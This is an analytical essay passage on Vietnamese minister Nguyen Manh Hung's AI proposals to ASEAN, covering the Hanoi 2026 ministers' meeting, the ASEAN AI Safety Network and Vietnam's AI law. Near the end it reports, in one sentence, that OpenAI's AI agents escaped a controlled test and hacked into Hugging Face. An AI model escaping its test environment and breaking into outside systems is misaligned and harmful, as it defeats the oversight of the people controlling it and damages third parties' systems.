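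Governments were also wary of burdening an industry they wanted to attract. In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) called the guide "business-friendly" and cited an estimate that AI could add up to $1 trillion to the region's economy by 2030.

This reply is convincing about binding rules, but ASEAN could have done more to follow up on a voluntary guide. In Bangkok, the ministers acknowledged ASEAN's checklist of practical steps to help governments apply its cyberspace norms, which are also voluntary. For AI, ASEAN could have asked each government to report every year how many public bodies and companies used the guide, without requiring any country to change its laws.

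Buyers can also make parts of the guide binding by contract. ASEAN suggested that organisations require their AI suppliers to disclose information such as their data sources and a model's safeguards. If a ministry bought AI only from companies that made these disclosures and completed the risk assessment, suppliers would have a financial reason to comply. Hung's call for more government purchasing would have fitted this approach, although VietNamNet does not report that he connected the two. Vietnam later put binding rules in its own AI law.

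## Hung as chair: the AI roundtables and the Hanoi ministers' meeting of 2026

Well before Vietnam's turn to chair the ADGMIN, Hung was speaking to visiting ministers at Vietnam International Digital Week, which began in 2022. At the event's 2024 and 2025 roundtables, he talked mostly about AI, which he had barely mentioned at ITU Digital World in 2021.

### The Digital Week roundtables

The theme of the 2024 week was "Virtual Assistant". ASEAN ministers and officials from the ASEAN Secretariat, the United Nations and the ITU attended the roundtable. Hung told them that AI was a tool and not a replacement for people, according to VOV World (2024), the international service of Vietnam's state radio. He said AI would process data and people would have more room to be creative.

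That is a fairly good description of an assistant that drafts letters for a civil servant, but whether a tool replaces anyone depends mostly on the employer. If an assistant lets five clerks do the work of ten, a ministry can clear its backlog or dismiss five clerks, and Hung's principle doesn't cover that choice.

He also called open-source AI a sustainable path that would build trust and prevent technological monopolies. Later, at an October 2025 roundtable on AI governance in Ninh Binh, he argued that it lets "small nations and startups" develop and master advanced technology together. A country that can't afford to train a large model can adapt a published one to its own language. But it still needs computers to run the model and depends on the original developer to publish the next version.

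In his 2025 speech, available in full online as *Opening remarks by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2025), Hung named four pillars for AI: strong institutions, modern infrastructure, talent and a human-centred culture. His ASEAN Future Forum speech in April 2024 had already included the first three, with talent called "skills", so he was mostly applying his general digital programme to AI.

The new idea was that AI must stay within "a narrow corridor" between chaos and control. The image probably comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where a strong state and a strong society keep each other in check. Hung also paired a strong state with an open society, but he wanted society to supply creativity and dialogue while the state safeguarded human values. He did not say who would restrain the state if it became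 too controlling.

The corridor rules out very few policies. One country could make developers get a licence before they release a powerful model, while its neighbour could let them release first and report accidents afterwards. Both governments could say they were in the corridor, since neither wants chaos or fear. Hung listed nine pairs of things to balance, such as big tech and start-ups, or open data and protected data, but did not say where the balance lay in any of them.

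Hung was more definite elsewhere in the speech. He said the task was "not to slow innovation". He also said that a strong state must safeguard human values, which seems to rule out letting AI companies regulate themselves.

In his speech, Hung told the ministers that they were shaping regional and global AI institutions, but he proposed no text or decision for them to approve. He also did not mention the ASEAN AI Safety Network, although his ministry's journal published the speech on 27 October, the day after ASEAN's leaders agreed to create the network.

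### "Problem first"

On 14 January 2026, the day before the 6th ADGMIN opened in Hanoi, Hung met ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, and explained his approach to AI. Bich Viet (2026) covered the conversation in *Vietnam promotes ASEAN digital cooperation*, written for the ministry's Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology (VJST).

Hung told Kao that other countries say "AI first", while Vietnam says "problem first". A health ministry that puts AI first might buy a diagnostic system and then look for hospitals to use it. One that started from the problem, such as long waits for scans, might find that it needed more radiographers and no new software. But Hung still assumed that AI would be the solution, since he said to identify the problem correctly "and then use AI to solve it".

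He thought this method suited ASEAN because its members still have large development needs. He also wanted ASEAN to have its own approach to AI, since countries that only follow others will struggle to gain a competitive advantage. These two aims conflict to some extent. The companies that lead in AI built general-purpose models first and found many of the uses later. Governments that begin with their own problems may spend their money well and still end up as customers of those companies. Kao told Hung that ASEAN's members did not want to be just users of AI.

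Hung's description of AI as "intellectual infrastructure" fits the second aim better. Governments build roads and power grids before they know every use people will make of them, and a government that thinks of AI this way would pay for computing power and data in advance. But it would not be starting from a particular problem, and it could come to depend on foreign suppliers for the infrastructure. In a comment on the Hanoi meeting, the Asia-Europe Institute at the University of Malaya argued that the region needs to assess who builds and controls what "connected intelligence" runs on.

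### A testbed, a network and a lead sector for each country

Hung offered Vietnam to ASEAN as a "testbed" for new ideas in digital technology and AI, and said Vietnam would put its own resources into the trials. Two days later, he expanded on the offer to Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, saying that AI needs controlled testing in real situations as well as technical testing, and that Vietnam has a large population and plenty of practical problems (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2026, *Viet Nam, Singapore eye stronger cooperation in 5G, AI governance*).

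This was more generous than his general praise of sandboxes in 2021, because the other members would get results without paying for them. However, Hung told Kao that Vietnam would share its lessons "if successful". Regulators elsewhere would learn at least as much from a failed trial, and Hung had said at the ITU event in 2021 that one country's failures could be useful to others. Neither report explains who would compensate Vietnamese people harmed in a trial. The results might also not apply in a country with a different language or laws.

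Teo told him that Singapore was developing tools to measure and test AI, had started a national testing programme and thought the approach would be more valuable across ASEAN. The two offers would fit together well, since Singapore could supply the tests and Vietnam the real hospitals and traffic to try systems in, but the ministry's report mentions no agreement to do this. Teo said she admired the "problem first" approach.

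In his opening speech on 15 January, Hung called for "a unified ASEAN AI network", according to VietNamNet, which doesn't explain what the network would connect. He may have meant computing centres, since Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh proposed at the same ceremony that each country build data centres and link them across the region. He could equally have meant laboratories or regulators.

Hung also suggested to Teo that each ASEAN country concentrate on one key sector and develop model projects for the others to copy. This would spare small ministries from needing expertise in everything, but the leading country might design its model around its own companies. Hung thought Vietnam could lead in 5G, where Vietnamese companies had network equipment to sell, and he offered to support Singapore on AI.

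### Hung's proposals and the texts from Hanoi

Besides the joint media statement (ASEAN, 2026), the ministers adopted a political declaration, the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (ASEAN, 2026), and the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030, which sets out digital cooperation from 2026 to 2030. The last column below follows a summary of the plan by Japan's trade promotion agency, *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030* (JETRO, 2026), except where the column cites Hung.

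| Hung's proposal | Joint media statement | Ha Noi Digital Declaration | Digital Masterplan 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Problem first" | No | "Real-life" uses of AI, and sandboxes for regional challenges | AI for uses such as environmental monitoring |
| ASEAN's own approach to AI | No | Closer policies and a "collective voice" in global AI governance | ASEAN AI standards, but "globally aligned" ones |
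| AI as infrastructure | No | Yes, as "intelligent infrastructure" | Yes, according to Hung |
| Vietnam as a testbed | No | Sandboxes, with no host named | Sandboxes and regional testbeds, with no host named |
| A unified AI network | Only the AI Safety Network | Only the AI Safety Network | Only the AI Safety Network |
| A lead sector for each country | No | No | Regional centres of excellence, with no countries named |
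| Open-source AI (from the roundtables) | Only "open-sources" in a work plan with China | No | No |

The line about infrastructure is the best sign of Vietnamese influence. In the declaration, the ministers recognised AI as "a new form of essential infrastructure: an intelligent infrastructure". Hung told Teo that Vietnam's new AI law also defines AI as "intelligent infrastructure". The "intellectual infrastructure" of his talk with Kao is probably another translation of the same Vietnamese phrase. The National Assembly had passed the law before the ministers met, so the wording probably came from the Vietnamese side, although one of Hung's officials may have suggested it rather than Hung himself. The line appears only in the preamble, where the ministers did not promise to build or pay for anything.

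The evidence on testbeds is weaker. Hung was already describing the masterplan's contents to Kao on 14 January, so the masterplan presumably included the line about regional testbeds before he made his offer. He seems to have been volunteering Vietnam for something ASEAN had already planned. The prime minister, too, urged ASEAN to promote sandboxes when he opened the meeting, VietnamPlus reported. He also asked members to put the ASEAN AI Guide into practice effectively.

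ASEAN moved partly away from an approach of its own. Its "globally aligned" standards are an attempt to fit in with other regions, although a country can follow global standards and still choose its own uses for AI. Such standards may be better for a company in Vietnam or Thailand that wants to sell abroad, because it would not have to satisfy one set of tests at home and another in Europe.

The ministers' decisions on AI also left most of the work with other countries. In the declaration, they agreed to deepen cooperation led by the Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore chairs, and supported by the AI Safety Network, a Malaysian project. In the joint statement, they only "noted" the working group's progress.

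The ministers went further on digital platforms. A year earlier in Bangkok, Hung had called for regulating platforms in response to online fraud, and the ministers now "welcomed" guidelines for platform regulation. No document links his proposal to the guidelines, and other governments had their own reasons to act. In *ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting 2026*, written for BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy that attended the meeting, Mah and Amjad (2026) counted online safety and platform governance among the areas where members agreed most clearly. Hung's ministry used a slightly stronger word for the result: VJST's *The 6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reported that the ministers had "approved" the guidelines.

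### The eight focus areas

VietNamNet reported that Hung proposed eight focus areas in his opening speech: infrastructure, digital government, trust and safety, inclusive development, talent, innovation, digital economy and trade, and the green transition.

The masterplan has eight "desired outcomes", and seven of them closely match Hung's areas. His remaining area, digital economy and trade, roughly matches the outcome on transforming industries, which also includes support for the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. Hung was therefore presenting the masterplan's structure to the meeting. His call in that speech for a new, unified master plan likewise referred to a plan that was already prepared, and the ministers adopted it the next day. The speech isn't evidence that Vietnam contributed a lot to the plan, though it may have done so as the incoming chair.

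The masterplan's seventh outcome is titled "Sustainable, Green, and AI-Driven Digital Transformation", but VietNamNet's version of Hung's list includes only the green part, perhaps because the reporter shortened it. Under that outcome, ASEAN plans to put its AI guides into practice and develop regional guidance on AI risks.

The plan is as voluntary as the guides. Its foreword offers members "a flexible framework" and states that the plan is not meant to impose obligations (ASEAN, *2030年东盟数字总体规划*, 2026, an online copy of the English text under a Chinese title). Mah and Amjad advised companies to read it as a signal of political intent, because national governments would still decide who could sell what. They also noticed that Singapore was stressing cybersecurity, Thailand scams and the Philippines small businesses. This uncoordinated split looks a little like Hung's idea of one sector for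 each country.

### Malaysia and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia originated the AI network that does appear in the Hanoi texts. The digital ministers endorsed it as a project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to a press release from MyDIGITAL, the agency that hosted the study team (*Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, 2025). ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration to establish the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, while Malaysia chaired ASEAN (ASEAN, 2025).

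Members are to use the network to share knowledge, coordinate research and develop safeguards against harms such as misinformation and fraud, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Suppose a Malaysian laboratory found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Malay. It could send its test to researchers in Brunei and Indonesia, who could check the versions used there. The network could not force the developer to fix the chatbot or a government to block it, because the arrangement is voluntary and non-binding.

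The leaders asked the digital ministers to settle how the network would operate and who would pay for it, with Malaysia preparing a formal proposal. After the Hanoi meeting, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported. Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* quotes him as saying that the ministers had "adopted" the declaration.

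The joint statement is more cautious. In it, the ministers described the leaders' declaration as a sign of commitment to getting the network running and did not mention a secretariat, a budget or a list of projects. Mah and Amjad found that the network's scope was unclear "even among member states".

It was still not formally in place six months later. Kao told a conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

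Even so, Malaysia's role is easy to trace from the project in Bangkok to the leaders' declaration, while Hung's unified network has no similar trail. He was vice-chair of the Bangkok meeting that endorsed Malaysia's project, but no known document shows that he helped design it.

### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam made its AI rules binding, while ASEAN kept its own voluntary. The National Assembly had "recently passed" the Law on Artificial Intelligence when Hung met Teo on 16 January 2026. The law took effect that March, along with a national AI ethics framework, a month before Hung left office. Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026) reports that the law requires humans to keep the power to oversee AI systems and intervene in their decisions. Developers, providers, deployers and users all have legal duties, and none can shift liability to the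 machine. The ASEAN AI Guide, by contrast, lets each organisation decide how much human control a system needs. ASEAN can still agree on binding rules when its members want them enough. Kao said in July that members had finished negotiating the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is legally binding and provides for cooperation on AI, and planned to sign it in November 2026.

### Vietnam's position after Hung

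Vietnam kept making AI proposals to its neighbours after Hung's departure in April. On 17 September 2026 Deputy Minister Hoang Minh attended a roundtable of Chinese and ASEAN ministers in Nanning, China. He proposed cooperation in three areas, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026):

- **Policy:** governments would share their experience of regulating AI and make their approaches more compatible.
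- **Safety research and testing:** institutes, universities and companies would share ways of assessing risk, with allowance for each country's language, culture and control over its data.
- **Training:** experts would visit one another's countries, and developers, regulators and users would learn new skills.

Minh also said that AI must serve people and not replace human authority, which is close to what Hung told the 2024 roundtable. But he emphasized safety research more than Hung had in his AI speeches. Viet Nam News doesn't report Minh mentioning "problem first", open-source AI or Hung's offer of Vietnam as a testbed.

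Later that month, reporters asked the ministry about calls to slow AI development. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to "slow the pace" of improving their models so that they had time to put safeguards in place and outside evaluators could check them. Four days later European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed working with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom to evaluate models and warn of dangers early.

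The ministry's research institute for digital technology answered on 30 September that one incident was not enough to conclude that AI in general had "spiraled out of human control". It said Vietnam would continue to use AI while strengthening its ability to govern the risks, an approach the institute considered similar to the Commission's. It pointed to the new law as evidence that Vietnam was already doing so.

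The ministry thus kept to Hung's position of October 2025 that the task was not to slow innovation. The institute was right that one escape doesn't prove a general loss of control, but the case for slowing down doesn't depend on proving that. Amodei's concern was whether safeguards would be ready before companies built more capable models. Vietnam's law can make a company answer for harm after an accident, but Vietnam has little say over how quickly foreign companies develop their next models.
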